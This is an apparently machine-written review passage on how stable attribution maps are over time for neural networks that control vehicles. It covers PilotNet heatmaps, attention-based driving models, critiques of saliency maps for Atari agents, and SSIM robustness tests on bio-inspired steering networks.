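# Evaluating the stability of explanations over time in continuous control

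## Closed-loop control, attribution and stability

An attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Researchers developed many of these methods on image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. Neural networks that steer cars, move robot arms or run industrial plants instead produce many outputs per second, and each output affects the inputs that follow. Evaluating the stability of explanations over time means asking how the attributions change across these outputs, and whether an observer can learn anything about the network from the changes.

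In continuous control, a learned function called the policy, or controller, turns observations into real-valued actions, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, at a steady rate. A rollout is one complete run of a policy in its environment. The explainer is the method that computes the attribution, and it is separate software from the policy.

### The control loop

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, a lane-keeping network from the chip company NVIDIA. The network takes the image from one forward-facing camera and returns one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. It is zero on a straight road, negative for a left turn and positive for a right turn. The system runs at 30 frames per second, so it issues 1,800 steering commands a minute.

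At each step, the car's camera takes an image (the observation), and the network computes a steering command (the action). The car turns slightly and moves forward, about a metre at motorway speed. This puts it in a new state, with a new position and heading relative to the road and the other traffic, and the camera takes the next image from there. Each action is therefore one cause of the next observation, and engineers call this arrangement a closed loop.

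The feedback already matters in training. DAVE-2 learned by imitating human drivers, and Bojarski and colleagues point out that a network trained only on good driving would slowly drift off the road, because it would have no examples of recovering from mistakes. They added images that looked as if the car were off-centre or at an angle to the road, each paired with a steering command that would bring it back within two seconds. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, call the underlying problem distribution shift, meaning that the network's own driving leads it into situations the expert may never have met.

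In an open-loop test, the tester plays back a recorded drive and compares the network's commands with the human driver's. Frame 901 is the same picture whatever the network commanded at frame 900. NVIDIA's simulator also starts from recorded video, but a small change closes the loop. After each command, it calculates where the car would now be and warps the next recorded frame to match that viewpoint. If the simulated car strays more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator puts it back and counts an intervention.

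*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on how much errors can grow once the loop is closed. If a policy errs with probability ε on the states that an expert visits, it makes Tε mistakes on average over T steps of the expert's recording, but can make as many as T²ε over T steps of its own driving. The number can grow this much because one mistake may lead to observations unlike any in the expert's data, where further mistakes are likely. With one error in 10,000 frames and a minute of driving (1,800 frames), the two figures are 0.18 and 324. Real policies need not come near the bound, although some tasks do attain it, and training on states that the policy itself reaches can bring the growth back to roughly linear.

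Averaging over recorded frames also ignores the order of the errors. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) observe in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that steering errors uncorrelated from frame to frame may only make the car weave a little, whereas a steady bias to one side ends in a crash. In their simulated city, two networks with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove.

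Recordings can still be useful. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for systems tested in both open and closed loop. Distance from the recorded human path had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with closed-loop driving score across seven systems, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An open-loop score that checks the planned path for collisions, road departures and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Both samples are very small, and even the better score ranked some systems in the wrong order.

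Much explanation research depends on interventions, and their effects carry forward in the same way as errors. If an experimenter covers the left lane marking in one recorded frame, the steering command for that frame may change, but the next frame stays the same. If the experimenter covers the marking while the network is driving, any change in the command alters the car's path, which changes the next image and the command that follows. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, reports that open-loop evaluation cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover. For the same reason, a masking experiment on recorded video can show that the marking affects a command, but not whether the car would have left the lane.

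### Attributing a real number

An attribution usually explains the score of one class for a classifier, but the action itself for a controller. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) represents a lane-keeping network as a function f from an image x to a steering angle between −25° (full left) and +25° (full right). For an image of 140 by 320 pixels, an attribution gives each of the 44,800 pixels a score for its contribution to that angle. These scores, displayed as an image, form an attribution map, which other papers call a saliency map, heatmap or attention map.

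A classifier's explanation can identify what changed the decision from one class to another, but a steering angle is a continuous value, and a change from 2.9° to 3.1° crosses no class boundary. Explaining a command of 3.1° therefore requires comparing it with another command, such as the one for a slightly altered image or the network's average. A controller that also sets throttle and brake has three outputs and so three attributions per frame, which may assign importance to different parts of the image.

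The simplest method takes the gradient of the action with respect to the input:

$$h_i(x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The score of pixel i is the rate at which the steering angle would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. On the steering scale above, a positive score means that brightening the pixel would move the steering angle further right.

Gradients take little compute, but they describe a model's behaviour only very close to one image. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note that an important feature can have a derivative near zero because its effect has already levelled off. They also added faint random noise to an image and followed the derivatives for a single pixel along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The derivatives fluctuated significantly, even though the two ends looked the same to a person and the classifier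 labelled every image on the line correctly. Successive frames from a moving car probably differ more than those two images did.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat h(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} h(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Each copy gets its own random noise of standard deviation σ, and the sharp local swings tend to cancel in the average. Smilkov and colleagues obtained good maps with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, later proved that the average converges to the covariance between a pixel's value and the network's output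 across the noisy copies, divided by σ². So a pixel scores high if the steering angle tends to rise and fall with its value when random noise is added to the whole picture.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to models. Let F be the set of input features and v(S) the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The score of feature i is

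$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of feature i, which is the change in output when i is added to the features in S. The formula takes a weighted average of this change over all subsets of the other features. For example, suppose a controller has two inputs, the car's offset from the lane centre and its heading. Its average command is 0° when neither is known, 2° given the offset alone, 4° given the heading alone, and 10° given both. The offset adds 2° if it is added first and 6° if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 4°. The heading adds 4° or 8°, so its Shapley value is 6°. The two values sum to 10°, the difference between the command given both inputs and the average command when neither is known.

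Computing exact Shapley values with 20 features requires considering 524,288 subsets for each feature, and every additional feature doubles that number. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that this amount of computation makes efficient approximations important in practice. A common approximation samples some of the subsets, so two runs on the same input can return slightly different scores.

### Four properties that "stability" can mean

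*Reproducibility* means that the same input gets the same explanation every time. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (2024) lists this as consistency, or how deterministic the explanation method is. A plain gradient is reproducible apart from numerical rounding. SmoothGrad and sampled Shapley values are reproducible only if the user fixes the random seed. This is weak assurance, because a fixed seed repeats one draw of the noise without making that draw more typical.

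*Robustness* means that a slightly altered input gets a similar explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give it a precise form, the local Lipschitz bound. Write E(x) for the attribution at input x. The explainer is locally Lipschitz at x if there are a radius δ and a constant L such that

$$\lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \quad\text{whenever}\quad \lVert x-x'\rVert<\delta$$

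The distance between two attributions is at most L times the distance between their inputs, so a smaller L means a more robust explanation. To estimate L, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched near each input for the altered copy with the largest ratio of attribution change to input change. For one photograph of a dog, they found a copy that looked almost identical and got the same label with nearly the same probability (0.7307 against 0.7308), but its gradient map was remarkably different. They add that no single value of L is right for every application.

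A large L may be due to the policy as much as to the explainer. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows that locally smooth models tend to have robust explanations. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, when the number of noisy copies is very large, SmoothGrad satisfies a Lipschitz bound whose constant is proportional to the network's steepest gradient and shrinks as σ increases. An engineer can therefore tighten the guarantee by increasing the noise, without changing the policy. However, the map then averages over images further from the one the car actually drove on, and some sampling error remains with any finite number of copies.

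*Temporal stability* is how little the attributions change from one time step to the next, relative to what changed in the scene and the policy. The raw measurement is attribution drift, the distance between E(xₜ) and E(xₜ₋₁). A robustness test also compares attributions for two inputs, but the experimenter picks a change small enough to leave the output almost the same. During a rollout, the road, the traffic and the policy's last action determine the change, and two frames a thirtieth of a second apart may differ by more than the radius δ.

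Pixel distance is also a poor guide to how much the scene has changed. A bump in the road shifts every edge in the image and produces a large distance even though the lane ahead is the same, whereas a traffic cone on the horizon changes only a few pixels. Small differences between neighbouring maps can also add up, so that over 1,800 frames the highlighted region can move from one side of the road to the other.

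*Faithfulness* is how well the attribution reflects what the policy depends on. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers judge explanations, calls it correctness. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on time-series classifiers, lists common ways to assess it, including randomising the model's parameters to see whether the explanation changes and deleting features step by step.

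None of the other three properties implies faithfulness. An explainer that returns the same picture of two lane markings for every frame is perfectly reproducible and has zero L and zero drift, but its output contains no information about the policy. A faithful explainer has to produce unsteady maps when the policy's dependence on the image is unsteady, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether stability is desirable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of explanation stability as a complement to faithfulness tests, not a replacement for them.

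### Three reasons for a jump

Suppose the attribution map for a lane-keeping network highlights the left lane marking at frame 900 and the right-hand kerb at frame 901. The scene may have changed because the marking ended or a lorry covered it, or the marking may still be there and the policy has changed what it relies on. The policy's parameters stay fixed during the drive, but a nonlinear network can depend on different pixels as the car enters a bend. A policy with memory also carries an internal state from earlier steps, so even an identical frame can produce a different action for different reasons. The remaining possibility is noise in the explainer, in which case another random draw might have left the map where it was.

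The map at frame 901 looks the same in all three cases, so the single-frame heatmaps common in driving research are not enough to distinguish them. Smilkov and colleagues faced a version of this problem with still photographs, where they could not tell in advance whether the speckle in a gradient map reflected how the network worked or had more superficial causes. The policy and the explainer are also hard to separate, because a derivative that swings between two nearly identical images is a true fact about the network's function, even if it has no bearing on how the car drives.

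Comparing two frames only partly separates the causes of a change in the attribution map, because in closed-loop control the policy's actions affect its next input. If the policy switches from relying on the lane marking to relying on the kerb at frame 901, and steers slightly differently as a result, the scene at frame 902 also differs, so the switch causes part of the next change in the map.

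## Driving networks explained one frame at a time

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, the NVIDIA engineers who built PilotNet (originally called DAVE-2) presented a method for finding the parts of a road image that most influence the network's steering (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017). They wanted to improve the system and give people grounds for trusting that it responded to the right cues. The method was fast enough to run on the test car's own computer, and a monitor in the car displayed the highlighted regions during the drive, but the published evidence consists of still images. Several later studies displayed attributions over a sequence of frames, but tested them one frame at a time or judged the sequence by eye.

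### How PilotNet's heatmaps work

PilotNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, which produce the steering command. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and outputs a stack of feature maps, which are grids with high values wherever the input matches a filter's pattern. Later feature maps are coarser than early ones, and each of their cells covers a larger part of the road image.

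The method first averages the feature maps within each layer, which gives five grids, A₁ to A₅. It enlarges the coarsest grid to the size of the one below, multiplies the two cell by cell, and repeats this down to the input:

$$M_5=A_5,\qquad M_l=A_l\odot U(M_{l+1})\quad\text{for } l=4,3,2,1$$

Here U is the enlargement and ⊙ is cell-by-cell multiplication. The method finally enlarges M₁ to the size of the image and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Because of the multiplication, a pixel scores high only if every layer is strongly active at its location.

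In Bojarski and colleagues' examples, the method highlights lane lines and the bases of cars but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a road without markings, it highlights the cars parked along the edge.

The formula includes neither the steering command nor the fully connected layers. Two networks with the same convolutional layers would get the same map even if one steered left and the other right, so the map, unlike a gradient, has no sign. The rescaling sets the brightest point in every frame to 1, so a patch can brighten from one frame to the next merely because activity elsewhere has fallen.

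### The shift test

A map built from activity alone might highlight conspicuous objects that have no effect on steering, so Bojarski and colleagues tested it. They selected every pixel above a threshold in the map and added a margin of 30 pixels, a width they chose by experiment. They shifted only this region sideways, then only the rest of the image, then the whole image. For each size of shift, they recorded the median change in the predicted 1/r over 200 images.

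Moving the salient region changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as moving the whole image. Moving the background had a much smaller effect. The paper plots the three curves but does not print their values, and its text gives no comparison more exact than "nearly as large."

The whole-image shift is a sensible comparison because PilotNet had learned to respond to such shifts in training. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that the team made the training images of a car at an angle to the road by shifting every pixel left or right by the same amount. PilotNet responded almost as strongly when only the highlighted region moved.

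The margin weakens this result. It turns a line one pixel wide into a band 61 pixels wide, and the test moves everything in the band, including the tarmac on either side of the line. The paper reports no comparison with other regions of the same size, so some of the effect may come from moving a large part of the road. The result is also a median, so the highlighted region may have mattered little in a sizeable minority of images.

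The 2020 report describes a dependence that the team discovered by driving the car instead. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, the team trained PilotNet on footage from the demonstration course. When the weather cleared, the car drove worse, and when the fencing and banners around the course changed, it failed to stay in its lane. Retraining on the new surroundings fixed both problems. A heatmap from an earlier run might have highlighted the fencing, but someone would have had to look at the right frame and recognise the highlighting as a sign of a problem.

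### Masking what the network attends to

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the heatmap into the network. Their network divides the image into 200 cells and multiplies each cell's features by a weight before predicting 1/r. These attention weights, which add up to 1, form the heatmap. They depend on the current image and on an internal state from earlier frames.

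A large weight passes information from a cell to the next stage of the network, but that stage may not use it. Kim and Canny therefore added a filter. They scattered 500 random points over the attention maps of consecutive frames, placing more where the weights were larger, and grouped the points into clusters in space and time. They then blacked out one cluster at a time in each frame and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. On two datasets of recorded driving, 62 per cent and 58 per cent of the clusters were spurious, so reading the raw map as a list of causes would have been mostly wrong.

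The filter can also discard real causes. If the left and right lane markings each give the network enough information to place the car, blacking out only one may not change the network's output, and the filter will discard both as spurious.

Clustering over time made it possible to follow a highlighted object from frame to frame, which PilotNet's maps did not allow. Kim and Canny used the clusters to simplify the maps but did not report how long a cluster lasted or how often the set of causal clusters changed.

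They showed that a training choice affects the maps. One setting encourages the network to attend to different parts of the image over time, and they trained networks with this setting at 0, 10 and 20. The higher values gave visibly wider maps, but the average steering errors on one dataset were similar, at 2.52°, 2.56° and 2.44°. Attention that moves across the image during a drive may therefore be a result of how the designer trained the network.

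### Maps shown over time

Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, worked with a driving network from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Its input is a top-down drawing of the scene, including the road layout, traffic lights and nearby vehicles, and its output is the car's next ten positions. Ordinary attention highlighted nearly everything that might matter. They forced the attended information through a single compressed vector, so that the network had to be selective, and measured how concentrated the resulting maps were by their entropy:

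$$S(\alpha)=-\sum_i \alpha_i\log\alpha_i$$

Entropy is low when a few cells hold most of the attention, but Kim and Bansal had no comparable score for change over time. They show maps from every fifth time step as a car passes between parked vehicles or stops at a junction, and describe the variation as smooth. Readers can judge this from the figures and a supplementary video, but they cannot compare the variation with another network's or tell how much would have counted as rough.

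Some of the smoothness probably comes from the input, since a top-down drawing does not shake when the car hits a bump. The attention map is also incomplete, because road geometry reaches the trajectory predictor through a separate branch that bypasses the attention weights. The network could therefore come to rely more on the road layout without any change in the attention map.

At some junctions the attention map did not highlight oncoming lanes. Kim and Bansal say that either the network had not taken account of those lanes or the map had failed to explain the network, but the frames they show are not enough to tell which.

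In *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, Du, Guo and Simpson (2019) got less tidy results from a steering network with memory. They computed gradient maps for successive frames of a video clip, and the highlighted features changed from frame to frame. They took this as a sign that changes between frames were important to the network, although noisy gradients could have the same effect. They then merged the maps into one image, in which the highlights clustered around road markings, other vehicles and their shadows. Merging made the maps easier to read but removed the information about how the highlights changed over time.

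Their most accurate network had no such memory, and its map contained regularly spaced blotches that did not match what they expected. In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) similarly report that the activation maps of CIL++, a network that drives from three cameras, were "far from human-readable" even when it drove perfectly. To address this, they penalised the network during training if its attention differed from masks marking vehicles, pedestrians, signs, lane markings and road borders. This improved the driving, especially when training data were scarce, and made the maps more intuitive. However, the maps look sensible partly because training pushed them to resemble the masks, so their appearance is weaker evidence of what the network depends on.

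### Consistency in closed-loop driving

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, studied a network while it drove in the CARLA simulator. Its inputs are a bird's-eye view, which it computes from cameras and lidar, and separate inputs for the route, speed, traffic lights and other information. Li and colleagues set each input to zero in turn and measured the driving score, which is out of 100 and combines route completion with penalties for infractions.

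| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Route | 20.64 |
| Target point | 32.64 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Bird's-eye view | 51.66 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| Previous speed | 93.92 |
| Map | 94.55 |
| Obstacles | 94.86 |
| Stop signs | 94.91 |
| High-level command | 96.61 |

They also plotted the gradient of the planned path with respect to each input during a drive. The network became more sensitive to traffic lights and stop signs at intersections, to obstacle information when something blocked the road, and to the map in turns. For the network's attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights, they compared the responses at three moments with the average over the whole observation period. From a bar chart, they concluded that each head's preferences stayed consistent over time, though they acknowledged that a few bars did not match the average.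 They gave no number for the consistency.

Gradient-based sensitivity to stop signs, obstacles and the map rises at plausible moments, yet removing any one of these inputs lowers the driving score by less than a point. This is probably because the bird's-eye view contains much of the same information, as Li and colleagues suggest for the map. The gradient reflects only small changes to an input, so it doesn't show whether the car can drive well without it. An attribution can therefore rise and fall convincingly with the traffic even though the car barely needs the input.

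The effect also depends on the kind of intervention. Substituting a different route while keeping the same target point did not significantly change the car's behaviour, but setting the route to zero cut the score by more than three quarters.

### Why single frames became the norm

Reviews of the field describe its methods in ways that fit single-frame evaluation. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, cover 84 publications. They call an explanation local if it applies to one input, and consider importance scores better suited to single inputs or groups of inputs than to a whole model. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, observe that much of the literature explains single neurons or networks, and only a handful of works explain an entire goal-based system such as a self-driving car.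 The claim that most studies assess isolated frames rests on these descriptions, not on a count of studies. In the driving studies above, some researchers do look at sequences, even if they do not measure them.

Researchers often explain driving networks one frame at a time, and the best-supported reason is that they inherited the practice from image classification. PilotNet's designers compared their method with earlier ones for image networks, and Li and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM, a heatmap technique from computer vision, to explain planned waypoints. Such methods produce a separate map for each frame of a drive and don't specify how to combine the maps.

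Kim and Canny's work used about 16 hours of recorded driving, which explains its lack of closed-loop tests. But recorded video keeps its frames in order, and Kim and Canny used that order to build their clusters. Anyone with the same recordings could have measured how far the maps moved between frames, so the reliance on recorded data does not explain why that measurement is missing.

The printed page probably has some influence. Du and colleagues merged a sequence of maps into a single image because it was easier to read, and Kim and Bansal put their fuller evidence in a separate video. But neither paper shows that publication format determined what the researchers measured.

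There is also no known correct attribution to compare a map with. Researchers can still detect a jump in the map, because they can calculate the distance between two maps without knowing which is right, but the jump is hard to interpret. The lack of a correct attribution also affects explanations of single frames, where researchers have often settled for maps that look sensible.

The computation required better accounts for the frame-by-frame explanations in the early work than for those in the later studies. Li and colleagues evaluated their network in closed loop with ten different inputs removed, and Porres and colleagues repeated their driving tests with three random seeds. Computing attributions along a single drive needs no repeated rollouts, and PilotNet's method ran live in the car in 2017. Researchers need repeated rollouts when they want to know how an intervention changes the rest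 of the drive.

### Stories that fail when someone tests them

Researchers have examined explanations of this kind more closely for game-playing agents. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to explain how agents played Atari games, making 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated a bright region as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed what the agent had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

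Atrey and colleagues then watched saliency maps over several episodes of play, wrote down three explanations the maps suggested, and tested them by editing the state of the game. The game redraws the screen after each edit, so the agent sees a consistent picture. By contrast, blacking out pixels or sliding lane markings across a fixed background can produce images that no camera would record.

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The map highlighted a gap in the wall, which seemed to support the popular account that agents learn to aim the ball through such tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlight was weaker on the left and stronger on the right, rather than simply moving with the gap. The map may still have been accurate for an agent that responded to tunnels only in certain places, but the general account did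 not hold.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was bright on the map throughout play. Altering the score changed the agent's reward, mostly because the agent died earlier, but the score's brightness over time stayed nearly the same. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but it showed the same pattern whether the agent played well or badly.

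Enemies in Amidar also seemed to get brighter on the saliency maps as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, the relationship between distance and brightness was statistically significant for only two of the five enemies. One tended to brighten as it approached, and the other tended to dim. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer or further away, all the correlations were between -0.063 and 0.063. Someone could still have found frames that appeared to support the original explanation, especially frames showing the enemy that tended to brighten.

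Atrey and colleagues chose these three cases because the behaviour was atypical, interesting or popular, so the cases do not give a failure rate for the 46 published claims. The agents also had no memory and pressed buttons rather than steering. But the risk of picking unrepresentative examples is at least as great in driving, where a minute of video contains 1,800 frames. The stills in the PilotNet paper suggest that the network follows lane markings much as a person would, and Bojarski and colleagues do not say how they picked the stills. Researchers could test this as Atrey and colleagues did, by moving the markings in a simulator, letting the simulator redraw the road, and checking whether both the highlight and the steering followed.

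### What one frame can establish

A researcher can answer some questions from a single frame by intervening on it. If blacking out a roadside banner changes the steering command, the banner affected the network's output for that image. One such case refutes the claim that the network responds only to the road. Without an intervention, a map gives the researcher only a hypothesis to test.

A single frame cannot show how often a dependence occurs or how long it lasts. By 2020, PilotNet could drive about 500 km on motorways before a person had to take over. At 100 km/h and 30 frames per second, that is 540,000 frames. If the trouble before a takeover lasts two seconds, a random sample of 200 frames from the drive has about a 2 per cent chance of including any of it. Even a frame from those two seconds would not show whether the map had looked the same for the previous hour or had changed just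 before the driver took over.

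## Lane-keeping networks tested with noisy camera images

A researcher can test whether nearly identical inputs get nearly identical attributions by adding random noise to a camera image, recomputing the attribution map and measuring how much it changed. Researchers in Austria and at MIT have used this test since 2020 on small networks that steer a car. The maps changed less in some designs than in others. But the maps describe only one part of each network, and the network whose maps changed least was not always the least likely to crash.

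### A steering network with 19 neurons

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first network in this line of work. Convolutional layers reduce the camera image to 32 features, and 19 artificial neurons with 253 connections turn these features into a steering command. This design, called a neural circuit policy (NCP), has sparse wiring based on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Signals pass from sensory neurons to interneurons, then to command neurons, and then to a motor neuron, which outputs the steering command. The command neurons also connect to one another and hold the policy's internal state.

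Co-author Ramin Hasani said in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that the networks focus on the curbside and the horizon, which he called "highly desirable" behaviour. In *New deep learning models*, a press release from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, he named interpretability and robustness as the design's two major advantages.

Lechner and colleagues tested the NCP against three larger networks, adding noise of variance 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to the camera images. One of the three, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a gated memory), did best on recorded driving but failed to drive properly under disturbances. The team also used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare attribution maps as the noise increased.

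### How SSIM compares two maps

Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced SSIM in 2004 to measure how far an image had degraded from its original. For two images a and b, it multiplies three terms:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\underbrace{\frac{2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1}}_{\text{luminance}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{2\sigma_a\sigma_b+C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2}}_{\text{contrast}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{\sigma_{ab}+C_3}{\sigma_a\sigma_b+C_3}}_{\text{structure}}$$

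Here μ is the mean brightness, σ the standard deviation and σ_ab the covariance of the two images. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by zero. The luminance term compares average brightness, the contrast term compares how widely the brightness varies, and the structure term is essentially the correlation between the images. A correlation can be negative, so SSIM ranges from −1 to 1. Only identical images score 1.

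If noise halves every attribution score in a four-pixel patch with scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.15. Without the constants in the SSIM formula, the luminance and contrast terms are both 0.8 and the structure term is 1, so SSIM is 0.64. If the noise instead rearranges the original scores into 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, the mean and standard deviation stay the same, but the correlation with the original patch is zero, so SSIM is also zero.

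Rescaling also affects the score. If the software rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, as PilotNet's method does, the original patch and the halved one become identical and score 1.

Software usually computes SSIM in a small window, slides the window across both images and averages the results. A window that is black in both maps scores 1, because only the constants remain in each fraction. This can raise the average for a network whose maps highlight a small area. Suppose that noise disturbs the highlights of two networks equally, giving an SSIM of 0.2 in the highlighted windows. If 80 per cent of the first network's windows and 40 per cent of the second's are black in both maps, the first averages 0.84 and the second 0.52.

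### Chemical and electrical synapses

Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, asked whether the NCP's wiring or its neurons accounted for its behaviour. In simplified form, the state x of neuron i changes as follows:

$$\dot x_i=-S(f_i)\,x_i+T(g_i)\,e_i$$

S(fᵢ) is the rate at which the neuron's earlier state decays, and T(gᵢ)eᵢ is the contribution from its inputs. The functions S and T keep these quantities within bounds. In a model of electrical synapses, fᵢ stays constant after training, which gives a standard continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN). In a model of chemical synapses, fᵢ depends on the current input and on the other neurons. This gives a liquid time-constant (LTC) network, in which earlier states decay faster in some situations than in others.

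The team trained five networks on recorded human driving in summer and winter, then tested them in VISTA, a simulator that generates new camera views from recorded drives. Each network drove 125 times per season at each noise level, and a run counted as a crash if the car left the road. The table gives the share of runs that crashed.

| Network | Variance 0.1, summer | Variance 0.1, winter | Variance 0.2, summer | Variance 0.2, winter |
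|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, NCP wiring, 19 neurons | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LTC, fully connected, 19 neurons | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| CT-RNN, NCP wiring, 19 neurons | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| CT-RNN, NCP wiring, 64 neurons | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| CT-RNN, fully connected, 64 neurons | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

Farsang and colleagues made the attribution maps with VisualBackProp, which several of PilotNet's engineers developed. Like the PilotNet method, it starts from the deepest convolutional layer and works back to the image. The team plotted the SSIM scores without printing their values. From the plot, they judged the LTC network with NCP wiring the most robust, and wrote that it extracts "nearly identical information" from clean and noisy images.

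Driving quality only partly followed this ranking. At variance 0.1, four of the five networks never crashed, so crash rates cannot show whether differences between their maps mattered. At variance 0.2 in summer, the LTC network with NCP wiring crashed about 14 times, compared with about 6 for the 64-neuron CT-RNN with NCP wiring, which has almost the same number of trainable parameters. In winter, the LTC network crashed about once and the CT-RNN about 4 times. Either difference could be due to chance. The fully connected CT-RNN clearly drove worst, but it crashed in 2 per cent of winter runs even without noise, so noise did not cause all of its crashes.

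Noise affected the steering even when the maps stayed nearly identical. In summer, noise of variance 0.1 raised the LTC network's fastest change in steering from 0.0081 to 0.0115, an increase of 42 per cent, although results varied widely between runs. The network still drove more smoothly than most of the others.

Farsang and colleagues also found that networks with NCP wiring had more focused maps, while the maps of fully connected networks highlighted irrelevant areas at the edges of the image. More focused maps probably contain more black windows, so some of the advantage in SSIM may come from the averaging, unless the noise brightened the dark areas.

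### Liquid resistance

*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, February 2026) continues the same line of work with a larger comparison. Farsang and Grosu multiplied the whole right-hand side of the neuron equation by a factor that depends on the input and the network's state. They call this factor liquid capacitance, and they call the input-dependent forgetting that LTC networks already have liquid resistance. An LC network has only liquid capacitance, while an LRC network has both.

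The comparison covered nine networks, each with 19 fully connected neurons. Three were standard gated designs (LSTM, GRU and MGU), and the others were a CT-RNN, an LTC network, two LC networks and two LRC networks. The two LC networks differ in whether a neuron uses one activation function for all its outgoing connections or learns a separate one for each, as do the two LRC networks.

For every network, Farsang and Grosu computed SSIM on 1,600 pairs of clean and noisy maps per season, at noise variances of 0.1 and 0.2, and averaged the results over three training runs. Both LRC networks had more robust maps than the gated and LC networks, which performed about equally. The LRC version with separate activation functions had the highest SSIM and the smallest variance in summer, and about the same SSIM as the other LRC version in winter. The results are again shown as boxplots without printed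 values, so the exact size of the advantage can't be determined.

The estimates are less certain than 1,600 image pairs might suggest, because neighbouring frames from a drive resemble one another and each design has only three trained networks to show how much SSIM varies between training runs. The LRC networks also have more trainable parameters than gated networks with the same number of neurons, which may have contributed to the result. Farsang and Grosu chose equal neuron counts because adding neurons to the smaller designs made them less interpretable.

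The study reports no crash rates or other driving results under noise, so it cannot show whether the networks with steadier maps also drove better.

Two related papers do include driving tests alongside maps, although the maps were judged by eye. Razzaq and Zhao (2026), in *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning*, adapted the NCP's wiring for a network that drives in a simple racing game. When they changed the colours and textures around the track, their network succeeded in 70 per cent of episodes and the next best, ContiFormer, in 55 per cent. Only these two networks had maps that consistently highlighted the road's horizon.

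The pattern did not hold in *Neuronal Stochastic Attention Circuit (NSAC) for Probabilistic Representation Learning* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2026). The paper's new network had consistent maps and a success rate of about 80 per cent with changed colours. Another network, SDE-Net, had a comparable success rate, although Razzaq and Zhao described its maps as weak and unreliable.

### Memory is missing from the map

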